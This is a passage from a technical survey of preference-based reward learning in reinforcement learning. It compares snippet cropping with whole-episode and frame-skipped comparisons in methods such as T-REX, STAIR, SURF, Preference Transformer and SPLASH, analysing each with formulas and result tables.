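| Opening of A (0–0) beats ending of B (0–3) | No | Yes |

The rule keeps the wrong comparison and discards the only one that shows a level score is better than a losing one. *SPLASH!* concludes that the earliest segments act as a lower bound, so the learned reward can't fall below its starting value when the game goes badly. This is slightly too strong, since the comparisons in the table don't prevent the network from rating B's ending below the openings. With many ranked defeats, though, the ending of every run except the worst is ranked above the opening of some other run.

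Dropping the rule would bring back the comparison in the last row, but the wrong one in the second row would remain, because that error comes from the inherited label. *SPLASH!* changes several things at once in its capture-the-flag experiment, so the results don't show how much harm the rule does by itself.

Pong may be an example from the original T-REX experiments. The best demonstration scored −6, so all 12 ranked episodes were defeats. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward overfitted to these defeats and preferred longer games without a significant win or loss. A reward that rises with time would also favour long games, but Brown and colleagues did not test whether the rule for choosing where snippets start was the cause.

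The rule should be harmless in steady running, where late snippets look so much like early ones that the network can't infer the time from them. It is also safe when progress can't be undone. In Breakout, for example, broken bricks stay broken, so a reward that rises over the episode is roughly what the designer wants. The rule discards about half of the possible pairs, but so many pairs overlap that this hardly matters.

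### Snippets from different stages

Starting both snippets at the same step would stop the time step from predicting the label, but it wouldn't guarantee a sensible comparison. At step 40, a fast robot may already be pulling the window handle while a slow one is still reaching for it. Luan and colleagues call this stage misalignment and study it in cases where a judge compares the snippets directly. When the stages differ, the judge's answer may be accurate but of little use.

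Suppose a task has 100 stages with five possible actions in each, and when a judge compares actions from different stages, the preference depends only on the stages. Such comparisons don't help the agent, which has to pass through every stage and so needs to know the best action within each. Each action shares its stage with only 4 of the other 499, so fewer than 1% of random comparisons help. Luan and colleagues argue that in this extreme case, the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the number of stages if pairs are chosen at random, and in proportion to the number of stages if both actions always come from the same stage.

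One test of whether real tasks have stages used a classifier trained to guess the time step from a single state in successful runs of simulated robot-arm tasks. The classifier was right 81% of the time. This shows that the state changes over time, but not that it changes in distinct stages, since a classifier could also guess the time step from the position of a train moving at constant speed.

The researchers also compared 20-step snippets from successful runs, making 20 judgements per task, and clearly preferred those that started later. This supports the assumption behind T-REX's rule for tasks that build towards a goal. However, the researchers did the labelling themselves, and the sample was small and included no failed runs.

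#### How STAIR detects a mismatch

STAIR measures how hard it is for the current policy to get from one state to another. Let p(y|x) be the discounted probability that the policy visits state y after starting from x, with later visits counting for less. The temporal distance is

d(x, y) = ln[p(y|y) / p(y|x)].

The distance from state x to state y is zero when they are the same state and grows as y becomes harder to reach from x. A network learns this distance by contrastive learning, without anyone having to define the stages. Training raises the network's score for pairs of states from the same trajectory and lowers it for pairs from different trajectories.

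For two snippets, STAIR averages four temporal distances: between their first states, between their last states, and between the first state of each and the last state of the other. A small average suggests that both snippets come from the same part of the task. STAIR then scores each candidate pair as

(2 − stage distance) × (0.1 + disagreement),

where disagreement is how much the predictions of several reward models differ, and the program scales both quantities to lie between 0 and 1. The judge gets the pairs with the highest scores. With these settings, perfect alignment at most doubles a pair's score, while disagreement can multiply it by 11. STAIR therefore only leans towards pairs from the same stage.

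In a second human study, the researchers judged 50 times per task whether the two snippets in a pair came from the same stage, without knowing which method had picked the pair. They answered yes more often for STAIR's pairs than for PEBBLE's. PEBBLE is a 2021 method that STAIR builds on, and in this study it chose pairs by disagreement alone.

#### What STAIR gained

The table gives success rates on a task in which a robot arm opens a door, averaged over five training runs.

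| Comparisons | STAIR | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 93% |

The gap is largest when there are few comparisons, but the results also varied most there. At 500 comparisons, the standard deviations were 23 and 18 percentage points. With 5,000 comparisons and a judge that answered wrongly 10% of the time, STAIR still led 99.9% to 91%.

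The judge in these experiments was a program that added up the true reward of each snippet. It compares snippets from different stages as accurately as any others, so STAIR's advantage must come from choosing more informative comparisons. Neither human study measured whether people also label same-stage pairs more accurately.

Stage alignment may not explain the whole gain either. STAIR also beat PEBBLE on simulated walking and running, which have no clear stages. Luan and colleagues suggest that STAIR creates a kind of curriculum in these tasks, in which the robot learns to stay upright from early comparisons and to move well from later ones.

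They also tried replacing the learned distance with a measure of how much the two snippets' time steps overlap, which worked less well. One problem with time steps is that an improving policy reaches each stage sooner, so the step numbers of old snippets become misleading. But a version that used the learned distance from the start of the episode, with the same overlap measure, also performed worse than STAIR, so the overlap measure may be part of the reason.

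### Cropping snippets that a judge has already compared

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) also crops at random offsets, but it starts from two 60-step snippets that the judge compared directly. The program picks a length between 45 and 55 steps, crops both snippets to that length at independently chosen starts, and keeps the judge's label. Each judged pair can produce 1,441 different cropped pairs. The researchers expect that a person would usually keep the same preference if the snippets were slightly shifted or shortened.

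This is much safer than cropping from a whole episode. The two starts can differ by at most 15 steps, so an early stretch is never compared with a very late one. Each crop also keeps at least 75% of what the judge saw, whereas a 50-step T-REX snippet keeps 5% of a 1,000-step episode.

The earlier model with independent, normally distributed rewards gives an idea of the difference. Suppose that both pieces now have the same mean reward and that the judge prefers the higher sum. If the crops keep a share q of the steps, their order agrees with the judge's label with probability

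½ + arcsin(√q)/π.

This comes to 83% for 45 steps out of 60 and 91% for 55 out of 60, but only 57% for 50 steps out of 1,000. Most disagreements are between pieces that were nearly tied. In real behaviour, neighbouring steps tend to have similar rewards, which should make SURF's labels more reliable than these figures.

SURF's crops can still cut out an important event at the edge of a snippet. Every crop keeps the middle 30 steps, but the last step appears in only 1 in 16 of the 45-step crops and 1 in 6 of the 55-step crops. If the judge preferred one snippet because the robot in the other fell over at the very end, most crops would leave out the fall.

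#### Does the cropping help?

SURF adds cropping to PEBBLE and also lets the reward model label pairs that nobody has judged when it is at least 99% confident. With both techniques, SURF needed 400 comparisons on a window-opening task to match a policy trained on the true reward, whereas PEBBLE needed 2,500.

To separate the effects of cropping and the extra labels, Park and colleagues trained a simulated walker with 100 comparisons, using PEBBLE alone, with each technique, and with both. Cropping improved the results with or without the extra labels. They found the same pattern on window opening with 400 comparisons and on hammering with 10,000. On the walker, cropping also worked better than randomly rescaling the states. Adding random noise to the states made the results worse.

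The exact amount of cropping mattered little. Park and colleagues varied the crop length by 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps either way, and every setting worked better than no cropping, although 20 did slightly worse than 10. This fits the idea that labels become less reliable as the crops differ more from what the judge saw.

The benefit may be smaller than these results suggest. The judge was again a program, so the experiments don't test whether people would keep their preferences after cropping. According to the published settings, the judge also saw 60-step snippets for SURF, before cropping, but 50-step snippets for PEBBLE, so some of the gain may come from showing the judge more behaviour. When Luan and colleagues compared STAIR with QPA, another method that crops judged snippets, they turned QPA's cropping off. One reason they gave was that QPA's developers had found cropping made little difference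 on the family of robot-arm tasks that includes window opening and hammering.

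## Comparing whole episodes with frames skipped

Cropping failed in Enduro, one of T-REX's eight Atari games, where the player drives a race car through traffic and scores by overtaking. When Brown and colleagues trained the reward network on short snippets, the resulting policy scored no points. They went back to comparing whole episodes, leaving out most of the frames.

### The Enduro recipe

The demonstrations were again 12 episodes from a partly trained agent, ranked by true score. Enduro is slow to learn even with the true reward. PPO scored nothing in its first 3,000 training updates, so Brown and colleagues took their episodes from update 3,100 onwards. The best scored 84 points and the average was 39.8. To make one training pair, the program did the following:

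1. Draw two of the 12 episodes at random.
2. Drop between 0 and 5 frames from the start of each.
3. Draw a stride k between 3 and 6, and keep only every k-th frame of both episodes.
4. Label the thinned copy of the higher-ranked episode as the better one.

Brown and colleagues made 2,000 pairs this way and trained the network for 10,000 steps, compared with 6,000 pairs and 30,000 steps for the other games. They also hid the lower half of the dashboard, which shows the car's position in the race.

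The policy averaged 586.8 points, seven times the score of the best demonstration. Like the other T-REX scores, this comes from the best of three training runs. Two methods that imitate demonstrations scored 8 and 0.28. A constant reward of 1 per step, which did well in Beam Rider and Q\*bert, scored 0 in Enduro, so an incentive to survive can't explain the result.

DI-engine's version of T-REX, in *ding.reward_model.trex_reward_model*, contains a block of code marked for use on Enduro that follows the same method. It draws a separate start offset for each episode and one stride for the pair. The block is off by default, although DI-engine's documentation describes a training set that includes the original episodes.

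The same file also keeps only every second observation in the snippets. Both kinds of training pair therefore skip frames in this version, and they differ mainly in how much of the episode they cover.

### 9,504 variants of 66 comparisons

Each pair of episodes has 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 variants, from six offsets for one episode, six for the other and four strides. The 66 pairs therefore have 9,504 variants in total. A random draw of 2,000 contains about 1,800 distinct variants, or roughly 27 per pair.

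Cropping episodes into snippets gives far more pairs than skipping frames. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), which builds on T-REX, lists four Enduro games played by people, with scores from 0 to 177. All four lasted 3,325 steps, or about 3.7 minutes, which fits the rule that the game ends if the player hasn't overtaken 200 cars by the end of the first day. None of T-REX's demonstrations scored above 84, so they should have lasted about as long. Two episodes of that length contain 10.7 million pairs of 50-step snippets.

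The 144 variants are also much more alike than snippets from different moments. If two copies of an episode have the same stride and one starts a step later, they show the same race a fifteenth of a second apart. A network that puts one variant of a pair in the right order will almost always get the other 143 right too. Snippets from different moments show different traffic, so each pair tests the network on something new.

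Thinning therefore does less than cropping to stop the network from relying on an oddity in one episode. Anything that stays on the screen for six steps, or 0.4 seconds, appears in every thinned copy. The network could still have used such details to tell the 12 Enduro episodes apart. It evidently learned something more general, since its reward led to much better driving than in any demonstration, but the number of variants doesn't explain why.

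### Why skipping frames preserves the ranking

Suppose an episode has rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the program keeps every k-th step, starting from step s. There are k possible starting phases, s = 0, 1, …, k − 1. Each step of the episode belongs to exactly one of them, so the k thinned sums add up to the full return. If each phase is equally likely, the average thinned sum is the return divided by k. In other words,

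k × (sum of the rewards at the kept steps)

is an unbiased estimate of the return. It may be too high or too low for a given phase, but the errors cancel on average.

We can also estimate the return from a snippet by multiplying its partial return by the episode length and dividing by the snippet length. This estimate is nearly unbiased when the snippet's start is random. Snippets and frame-skipped episodes differ in how far off a single estimate can be. In the earlier window-opening example, the true returns are 50.5 and 25.25. The table compares estimates from ten consecutive steps with estimates from every tenth step.

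| Ten steps used | Estimates for the good run | Estimates for the bad run |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive | 5.5 to 95.5 | 2.75 to 47.75 |
| Every tenth | 46 to 55 | 23 to 27.5 |

Both methods use ten observations per run, but taking consecutive steps puts 22% of pairs in the wrong order, while taking every tenth step puts none.

This advantage depends on neighbouring steps having similar rewards, so that each kept step represents the ones around it. In the earlier model, where step rewards are independent, spreading the steps out doesn't help. Keeping every sixth step of a 1,000-step episode leaves 167 steps, and ranking two episodes by the rewards of those steps agrees with the label 82% of the time, the same as for 167 consecutive steps. In a racing game, the car's speed and the traffic change gradually, so the independence assumption is far too pessimistic.

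#### Do offsets of 0 to 5 give every phase an equal chance?

The starting phase is the remainder when the offset is divided by the stride. With a stride of 3, the six offsets give phases 0, 1, 2, 0, 1 and 2, so each phase is equally likely. With a stride of 6, each phase comes up once, so they are again equally likely. With a stride of 4, the phases are 0, 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, so phases 0 and 1 are twice as likely as the others. With a stride of 5, phase 0 is twice as likely as each of the other four.

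Even with a stride of 3, the estimate is slightly biased. Offsets of 3, 4 and 5 drop the first three steps, so those steps get half the weight they should. Only a stride of 6 gives every step equal weight.

Neither the uneven phases nor the trimming should matter in practice. The uneven phases would distort the comparison only if the reward depended on whether the step number was, say, a multiple of 5. Trimming removes at most a third of a second from a race that lasts minutes. Drawing the offset from 0 to k − 1 instead would make the estimate exact.

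### Events between the kept frames

An event that lasts d steps falls on a kept step with probability d/k if d is less than k, and with certainty if d is at least k. At a stride of 6, a two-step event has a one-in-three chance of falling on a kept step. When it does, that step stands for six, so the event counts three times as much as it should. The average over all thinned copies is still right, but many copies omit the event, which is the same problem cropping has with rare rewards.

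This problem is smaller with Atari observations. Brown and colleagues gave the network stacks of four frames, which in the standard Atari set-up are the screens from the four most recent steps. An observation kept at step 100 therefore also shows steps 97, 98 and 99. The chance that an event appears in a kept stack rises to (d + 3)/k, capped at 1. The table gives the figures for an event lasting one step, assuming all phases are equally likely.

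| Stride | Observations kept out of 3,325 | Event falls on a kept step | Event appears in a kept stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,108 | 33% | 100% |
| 4 | 831 | 25% | 100% |
| 5 | 665 | 20% | 80% |
| 6 | 554 | 17% | 67% |

By comparison, a 50-step snippet from such an episode contains the step of a given event only about 1.5% of the time.

Stacks also preserve information about motion. Four successive screens show which of two cars is overtaking, but a single picture of them side by side doesn't. Skipping removes whole stacks, so each one that remains still shows the motion. If a program stored single screens and skipped some of them, the network would lose this information.

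### From thinned episodes to a reward at every step

During training, the network adds up its outputs over 554 to 1,108 observations per episode. Afterwards, the agent receives an output at every step, so the total for an episode is three to six times as large. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gives. If the totals for two episodes thinned with a stride of 4 differ by 2, the formula gives an 88% chance that the one with the higher total is better. Over all the frames, the difference grows to about 8 and the chance rises to 99.97%.

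Using different strides also creates a slight inconsistency. The summed rewards of the same two episodes differ by about twice as much at a stride of 3 as at a stride of 6, although the label is equally certain. Multiplying each sum by its stride would fix this. DI-engine's code doesn't do so, and Brown and colleagues don't mention doing it.

The length of the sums has a larger effect. Suppose the network gives the better episode an average of 0.01 more per observation. Over a 75-step snippet, this adds up to 0.75 and a predicted probability of 68%, so training continues to increase the difference. Over 831 observations, it adds up to 8.3, the probability is above 99.9%, and the gradient nearly vanishes. Whole-episode training can therefore stop while the differences between individual steps are still tiny. Brown and colleagues then pass each output through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function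 with values between 0 and 1. Near zero, raising the output by 0.01 raises the sigmoid's value by only 0.0025, from 0.5 to 0.5025. The Enduro policy still learned well, but such small differences can make the reward harder for some reinforcement learning algorithms to use.

### Saving memory

An Atari observation is usually four images of 84 × 84 pixels, which take up 113 kilobytes when each pixel is a 32-bit number. A pair of full Enduro episodes takes up about 750 megabytes, not counting the network's intermediate results. A stride of 3 cuts this to 250 megabytes, and a stride of 6 cuts it to 125 megabytes. A pair of snippets with 50 to 100 observations each takes up 11 to 23 megabytes.

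Skipping frames was convenient but perhaps not essential. Brown and colleagues used a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, which could probably have handled one pair of full episodes at a time, though more slowly.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* avoids the problem without skipping frames. Its method, Bayesian REX, trains a network to summarise each observation as 64 numbers, called features, then freezes the network. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the program can add up each feature over a whole episode once, store the 64 totals, and compute the episode's predicted return for any set of weights as a weighted sum of those totals. With 66 comparisons between whole episodes, a laptop could test 100,000 sets of weights in about five minutes.

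Given the same 12 demonstrations per game as T-REX, Bayesian REX scored 487.7 in Enduro, below T-REX's 586.8 but far above the best demonstration's score. It did better than snippet-trained T-REX in Beam Rider, Breakout and Space Invaders, and about as well in Seaquest. Whole-episode comparisons can therefore work outside Enduro. But this isn't a fair test of episodes against snippets, because Bayesian REX learned its features from extra tasks, such as predicting the next screen and the number of steps between two screens.

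### Estimating a return from random steps

Sampling frames at regular intervals is one way to estimate a long sum from a few of its terms. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, sample steps at random instead. In their problem, the agent receives one number at the end of each episode, its return, and has to work out a reward for every step. The usual approach trains a network so that its outputs add up to the known return, so each update requires running the network on every step of the episode.

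Randomized return decomposition draws K of the T steps at random and uses

(T/K) × (sum of the predicted rewards at the K steps)

as the predicted return. This is also an unbiased estimate, and training minimises its squared distance from the true return. Ren and colleagues prove that, on average, this loss equals the loss computed from all the steps plus

T² × V × (1/K) × [1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)],

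where V is the variance of the predicted rewards within the episode. The extra term penalises rewards that vary a lot from step to step. It shrinks as K grows and disappears when K = T. At K = 1, the best solution is the same average over episodes that SSRR's one-step snippets would teach.

In simulated running tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, Ren and colleagues sampled K = 64 steps per episode, about one in 16 for the longest episodes. For a 1,000-step episode, the standard deviation of the estimated return is then 121 times that of the per-step rewards, compared with 1,000 times for K = 1. Their method generally outperformed four earlier ones over 30 training runs, and the learned rewards closely tracked how far the robot moved at each step.

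When Ren and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the loss, results got worse in most tasks. They suggest that the penalty helps because many different rewards can fit a small number of returns, and it favours smooth ones. They also varied K from 1 to 128 with the number of steps per update fixed at 256. Larger values generally did better, but the gains at the top of the range were small except on HalfCheetah, which has the longest episodes because falling doesn't end them early.

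The method also worked when far more frames were skipped. In Atari, each update used 32 steps from an episode, although a game of Pong can last more than 20,000. It beat every other method tested in three of four games, with five training runs each. *SPLASH!* also skips more of each episode than T-REX does.

#### Does this carry over to preferences?

Ren and colleagues suggest applying their idea to preference-based reward models but leave it for future work. Their network receives the actual return, which contains much more information than a label marking one episode as better.

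We can still work out roughly what random or regular skipping does to the preference loss. Let P be the probability the model would give the preferred episode if it used every step, and let W be the variance that skipping adds to the estimated difference in returns. For small errors, the expected cross-entropy loss is approximately

loss on the full episodes + ½ × P(1 − P) × W.

Skipping therefore penalises uneven rewards here too, but the penalty shrinks as the model becomes confident, because P(1 − P) goes to zero. With random skipping, any variation in reward over the episode adds to W. With regular skipping, a reward that rises slowly through the race adds almost nothing, while one that flickers between neighbouring frames adds a lot. Regular skipping should favour rewards that change smoothly over time, which may have helped in Enduro.

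Keeping frames at regular intervals can misrepresent repetitive behaviour. If a robot's gait repeats every six frames and only every sixth frame is kept, all the kept frames show the same point in the gait, so the thinned copy could miss all the good moments or include every one. Varying the interval and the starting frame, as T-REX does, reduces this risk across the training set, though each copy can still be misleading.

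### Why snippets may have failed in Enduro

The only evidence that whole episodes work better than snippets in Enduro is one sentence in the T-REX paper. Brown and colleagues don't publish a table comparing the two or say which snippet lengths they tried, how many runs they did or whether they applied the start-time rule. Switching to whole episodes also changed the number of training pairs and training steps. The paper doesn't explain why snippets failed, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

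The start-time rule is a plausible cause, if they used it. Enduro's scenery changes with the time of day, from daylight through snow and dusk to night and fog. A network could satisfy the rule by rewarding late scenery, since the preferred snippet never starts earlier. The agent can't make night fall sooner, so this reward would give every way of driving the same total and be as uninformative as the constant reward, which scored 0. In Breakout or Space Invaders, the agent can reach the late-game screens by playing well. Comparing whole episodes of equal length removes this shortcut.

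Another possibility is that short snippets of Enduro contain too little overtaking. The best demonstration gained a point about every 40 steps and the average one about every 84. If points come at random moments, a 75-step snippet from the best episode contains more of them than one from an average episode only 61% of the time, with a tie in another 22%. But this can't be the full explanation, because snippets worked well in Breakout, where the difference in rate was smaller. A policy that scored 27.7 there gained a point every 31 steps, and one that scored 15.8 did so every 38. However, Breakout's missing bricks also show how well the game has gone so far, whereas Enduro's traffic doesn't.

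The odometer may also have helped the whole-episode version. Brown and colleagues hid the car's position on the dashboard but apparently left the odometer visible. Their maps of which parts of the screen influence the predicted reward highlight the odometer in both the highest-rated and lowest-rated frames. A reward that rises with the distance on the odometer would rank whole races well and encourage fast driving. The network also responded to traffic, since the highest-rated frame shows the car passing another and the lowest-rated frame shows it falling behind.

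Finally, a score of zero may exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of training. An agent in Enduro earns nothing until it can drive reasonably well, so a slightly worse reward could lower its score from hundreds of points to zero. Bayesian REX found a large difference in Enduro scores between two rewards learned from the same 66 comparisons. A policy trained on the average of the plausible rewards scored 487.7, while one trained on the single most probable reward scored 135.0. T-REX's own whole-episode method scored almost nothing when people supplied the rankings.

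D-REX scored 247.9 in Enduro, against 134 for its best demonstration. If it used its usual Atari snippets, snippets can work in this game. A direct test would train on the same ranked episodes with several snippet lengths, with and without the start-time rule, and compare the results over many runs.

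## What a whole episode shows that a snippet cannot

Cropping an episode can hide how it ended, the order of the agent's actions, and earlier events that change what a later step is worth.

A snippet may not show the outcome. If a robot arm has to carry a cup of water to a table, a snippet of it carrying the cup steadily looks the same whether it later sets the cup down or drops it. A snippet also may not show the order of events. If a robot should sand a shelf and then paint it, but paints it first, one snippet can show good painting and another good sanding without either showing the mistake. Finally, a snippet may leave out earlier events that affect the value of later ones. In a game with a locked chest, standing at the chest is worth something only if the player has already picked up the key, and a snippet of the player at the chest doesn't show whether that happened.

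Order is a special case of dependence on earlier events. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and Reynouard, 2020) describes agents that should receive a reward only after completing a series of tasks. Such rewards are called non-Markovian because they depend on the history as well as the current state and action.

When snippets inherit their labels from whole episodes, the labels preserve some of this information. If the arm later drops the cup, the snippet of it carrying the cup steadily gets the worse label, although nothing in the snippet explains why. A judge who watched only that snippet would not know about the drop. In some tasks, the current state records what happened earlier. If the screen shows the score, or an icon for the key, a single frame contains what the judge needs.

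### Why the reward model needs a memory

Comparing whole episodes isn't enough if the reward model scores each state separately, as T-REX's does. Suppose the state is just the player's position, and each step at the chest earns 1 point if the player has the key. In episode A, the player spends 10 steps at the key and then 40 at the chest. In episode B, the player spends 40 steps at the chest and then 10 at the key. The true returns are 40 and 0. Any reward based on position alone gives both episodes the same total, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives each episode a 50% chance of being preferred, so training can't bring the loss on this pair below ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

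The problem disappears if the state also records whether the player has the key. When the designer knows the subtasks in advance, a program can keep this record. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, use a finite automaton, a small diagram whose nodes stand for the stages of a task and whose arrows show what moves the agent from one stage to the next. The program ranks trajectories by

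score = w₁ × (subgoals completed in the right order) − w₂ × (distance to the next subgoal),

with w₁ much larger than w₂. If the weights are 10 and 1, an agent that has completed two subgoals and is 6 cells from the next scores 14, and one that has completed one subgoal and is 1 cell from the next scores 9. The program uses the scores only to decide which trajectory is better, then learns a reward from these preferences. The automaton's current node is part of the agent's state, so the same position can have a different value at each stage. On a snippet from the middle of an episode, the automaton would start at its first node and miss everything the agent had already completed.

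Alinejad and colleagues report that their method produces better policies than methods that turn such automata directly into numerical rewards. But it still requires someone to write down the subgoals and their order, and preference learning is most useful when people can't specify the task that way.

### Learning the memory from labels on whole episodes

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, learn the memory along with the reward. They assume that the judge keeps a hidden state h, which changes with each step and affects the reward:

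hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ), return = sum over t of R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁).

Here, s is the state and a is the action. The program has to learn both the reward function R and the update rule δ, with no instructions about what h should record. For δ it uses an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from step to step. Each training example is a whole trajectory labelled with its return, and training minimises the squared error in the predicted return. Early and colleagues leave learning from comparisons to future work.

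They built five tasks in which the state leaves out something that matters. In the first four, the agent moves around a square for 100 steps and the state contains only its position.

| Task | What the reward depends on |
|---|---|
| Timer | A treasure zone costs 1 point per step for the first 50 steps, then pays 1 |
| Moving | The treasure zone slides left and right |
| Key | The treasure zone pays only if the agent has visited a key zone |
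| Charger | The treasure zone pays more the longer the agent has spent charging, up to a limit |
| Lunar Lander | A spacecraft must spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover |

On the Key task, a memoryless network, which scored each step separately, had a mean squared error of 7.76 in its predicted returns. The best model overall, which combines the LSTM's memory with the current state, had an error of 0.39. On almost every measure, Early and colleagues had to swap at least 30% of the labels before this model did as badly as the memoryless network did with clean labels.

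They then trained agents on the learned rewards, with the LSTM's hidden state as an extra input. Agents trained with the best model did nearly as well as agents given the true reward and the true hidden state, and outperformed them on Timer and Lunar Lander. Agents given the true reward but no hidden state did poorly. The policy therefore needs a memory too, because where the agent should go next depends on whether it already has the key.

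These were favourable conditions. A program supplied the labels, 5,000 for each of the first four tasks. The researchers limited the memory to two numbers because they knew two would be enough. On Lunar Lander they reported only the best five of ten reward models, chosen by error against the true step rewards, which wouldn't be available in practice. They also trained only on whole trajectories, so the experiments show that these tasks need a memory but not how much of an episode the labels have to cover.

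### How far back the memory has to reach

A snippet can teach a history-dependent reward if it is long enough to contain the earlier event. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) learns such rewards from snippets that people compared directly. For each step, its network outputs a reward based on the snippet up to that step and a weight based on the whole snippet. The weighted sum of the rewards replaces the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a few critical moments can decide the comparison.

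The researchers judged 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset themselves. They trained policies offline on each learned reward and averaged the results over eight runs. In the table, locomotion and maze scores are scaled so that an expert gets 100, and manipulation scores are success rates in per cent.

| Tasks | No memory | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
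| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot-arm manipulation | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Memory can't account for all of this improvement. The LSTM, which Kim and colleagues adapted from Early and colleagues, also has a memory, but it gained only four points in the mazes and did worse than the memoryless network at manipulation. The Preference Transformer also did well when the labels came from a program that added up step rewards, so history made no difference to them. Kim and colleagues suggest that the Preference Transformer's reward is easier to learn from.

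A double backflip is a clearer test because the reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already rotated. With 300 human comparisons, the simulated one-legged robot learned double backflips, but one trained on a memoryless reward did not.

In this method, the trained network scores a new step using only that step and the ones just before it, up to the length of a training snippet. That is long enough to cover a backflip, but too short to include the moment when a player picked up a key several minutes earlier.

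### SPLASH: comparing whole games of capture-the-flag

*SPLASH!* applies whole-episode comparison to a long game with distinct stages. Two teams of two boats play capture-the-flag on a 160 by 80 metre field. A boat scores by reaching the opponents' flag and bringing it back to its own side without being tagged. A tagged boat must return to its own flag before playing again.

A snippet of capture-the-flag may show only defence or only a retreat, so *SPLASH!* compares whole games. It gets its preference labels by injecting noise, as D-REX does.

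1. People played 50 games using high-level commands such as "attack", "guard" and "retreat", and a program trained a policy to copy their choices.
2. The program ran this policy with 50%, 67%, 83% or 100% of its commands chosen at random. It played 100 games at each level, each lasting up to 750 seconds, and added games in which the boats do nothing.
3. It ranked the games from least to most noise, with the do-nothing games last.
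4. It kept one state from every 40 time steps and paired each game with every game from the other noise levels.
5. It discarded pairs whose label contradicted the score or the result.

The two games in a pair have equal length. The limit of ten captures per team probably helped with this, since few games would end before time ran out.

If each of the simulator's ten updates per second is one time step, a 750-second game has 7,500 steps, and the program keeps about 188 of them, one every four seconds. This should lose little information, because a boat at top speed covers only 6 metres in four seconds. Each observation also includes the number of captures by each team and whether each boat is tagged or carrying a flag, so signs of important events usually last much longer than four seconds.

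#### Using the score and the result

The score of a game is the team's captures minus the opponents' captures. A pair stays in the training data only if the less noisy game has at least as high a score and at least as good a result. If the policy loses 0–1 at 50% noise and wins 1–0 at 83%, the program discards the pair. It keeps pairs with equal scores and labels them by noise. When the scores in a remaining pair differ, the label therefore agrees with the score. This filter suits whole games better than snippets, because events outside a snippet may have decided the score.

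An extra loss term, which ignores drawn games, trains the reward to be higher in the last state of a won game than in the first state of either game in the pair, and lower in the last state of a lost game. It lets the reward fall below its starting value when a game goes badly. *SPLASH!* argues that D-REX's start-time rule prevents this.

The published formula treats wins and defeats unequally. Let p be the Bradley–Terry probability that the last state is better than the first. For a win the loss is −ln p, which levels off at zero as p approaches 1. For a defeat it is +ln p, which has no lower limit, whereas ordinary cross-entropy would use −ln(1 − p). Once the two states' rewards differ by 3 in the right direction, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.05 for a win and 0.95 for a defeat. Training would therefore keep lowering the reward at the end of lost games long after the two states were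 ranked correctly. Training lasted only ten passes over the data, so the effect may have been small.

#### Smoothing the reward between samples

The ranking loss doesn't cover the states that the program skips, so their rewards could be erratic. *SPLASH!* adds two penalties to discourage this. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards of three successive sampled states, the penalties are proportional to

|r₂ − r₁| and |r₃ − 2r₂ + r₁|,

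averaged over the game. The first penalises a reward that keeps going up and down. It doesn't penalise a sudden rise more than a gradual one, because a rise of 1 adds 1 to the total however many samples it takes. The second penalty does distinguish them. A sudden rise of 1 adds 2 to the total, while an even rise over ten samples adds only 0.2. It therefore favours a reward that climbs as a boat carries the flag home over one that jumps at the moment of capture, which should make the reward easier for an agent to learn from.

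Both penalties appear to use only the sampled states, so they affect the skipped ones indirectly, by favouring networks whose output changes slowly.

### The test against D-REX

*SPLASH!* compares its method with D-REX using the same cloned policy, noise levels and number of games, and 256,000 training pairs for each method. That figure matches the number of possible pairs of trajectories from different levels. With 80% of the games used for training, all the pairs come from only 400 games, 80 at each of the five levels (including the do-nothing games). Each game has two boats, so each level has 160 trajectories, and the ten pairs of levels give 10 × 160 × 160 = 256,000. This is the count before the program discards any pairs, so SPLASH may have trained on fewer.

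The count also implies that each boat's view of a game is a separate trajectory. Both boats then get the label for the team's game, even if only one contributed to the result. Comparing whole episodes avoids giving a snippet the label of the episode it came from, but each boat still inherits its team's label.

The researchers trained only on games with at least 50% noise and a score of 2 or less, so that they could test the rewards on better play. In the plot of predicted against true return, SPLASH's predictions were much closer to the true values than D-REX's. They were also accurate for the human games and for the policy at lower noise levels, neither of which was in the training data. In a second plot, which shows the reward over time in one game, SPLASH's reward rises as the blue team gains captures and falls when the red team scores. D-REX's reward is so noisy that gains and losses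 of progress are hard to see.

#### What accounts for the difference

The two methods differ in at least four ways, and the ablation study, which removes components one at a time, covers only three of them.

| Component | D-REX | SPLASH | Removed in the ablation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole games instead of snippets | No | Yes | No |
| Discarding pairs that contradict the score or result | No | Yes | Yes |
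| Comparing first and last states | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smoothing penalties | No | Yes | Yes |

*SPLASH!* reports that the three components it removed help reduce noise in the reward and make it track progress better. No version of the method uses snippets, so the study doesn't show whether whole games helped. A direct test would train one reward on snippets and another on downsampled whole games, with the same ranking loss and no other additions. It would also have to vary the snippet length, which *SPLASH!* doesn't give for D-REX.

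The other components could explain much of this finding. SPLASH used the score to filter its labels and the episode's result to compare first and last states, while D-REX trained with neither. The evaluation then measured how well the learned reward tracked the score. SPLASH's smoothing penalties would also make the reward curve less noisy whatever the training data, so D-REX's curve may be ragged partly because it lacked them.

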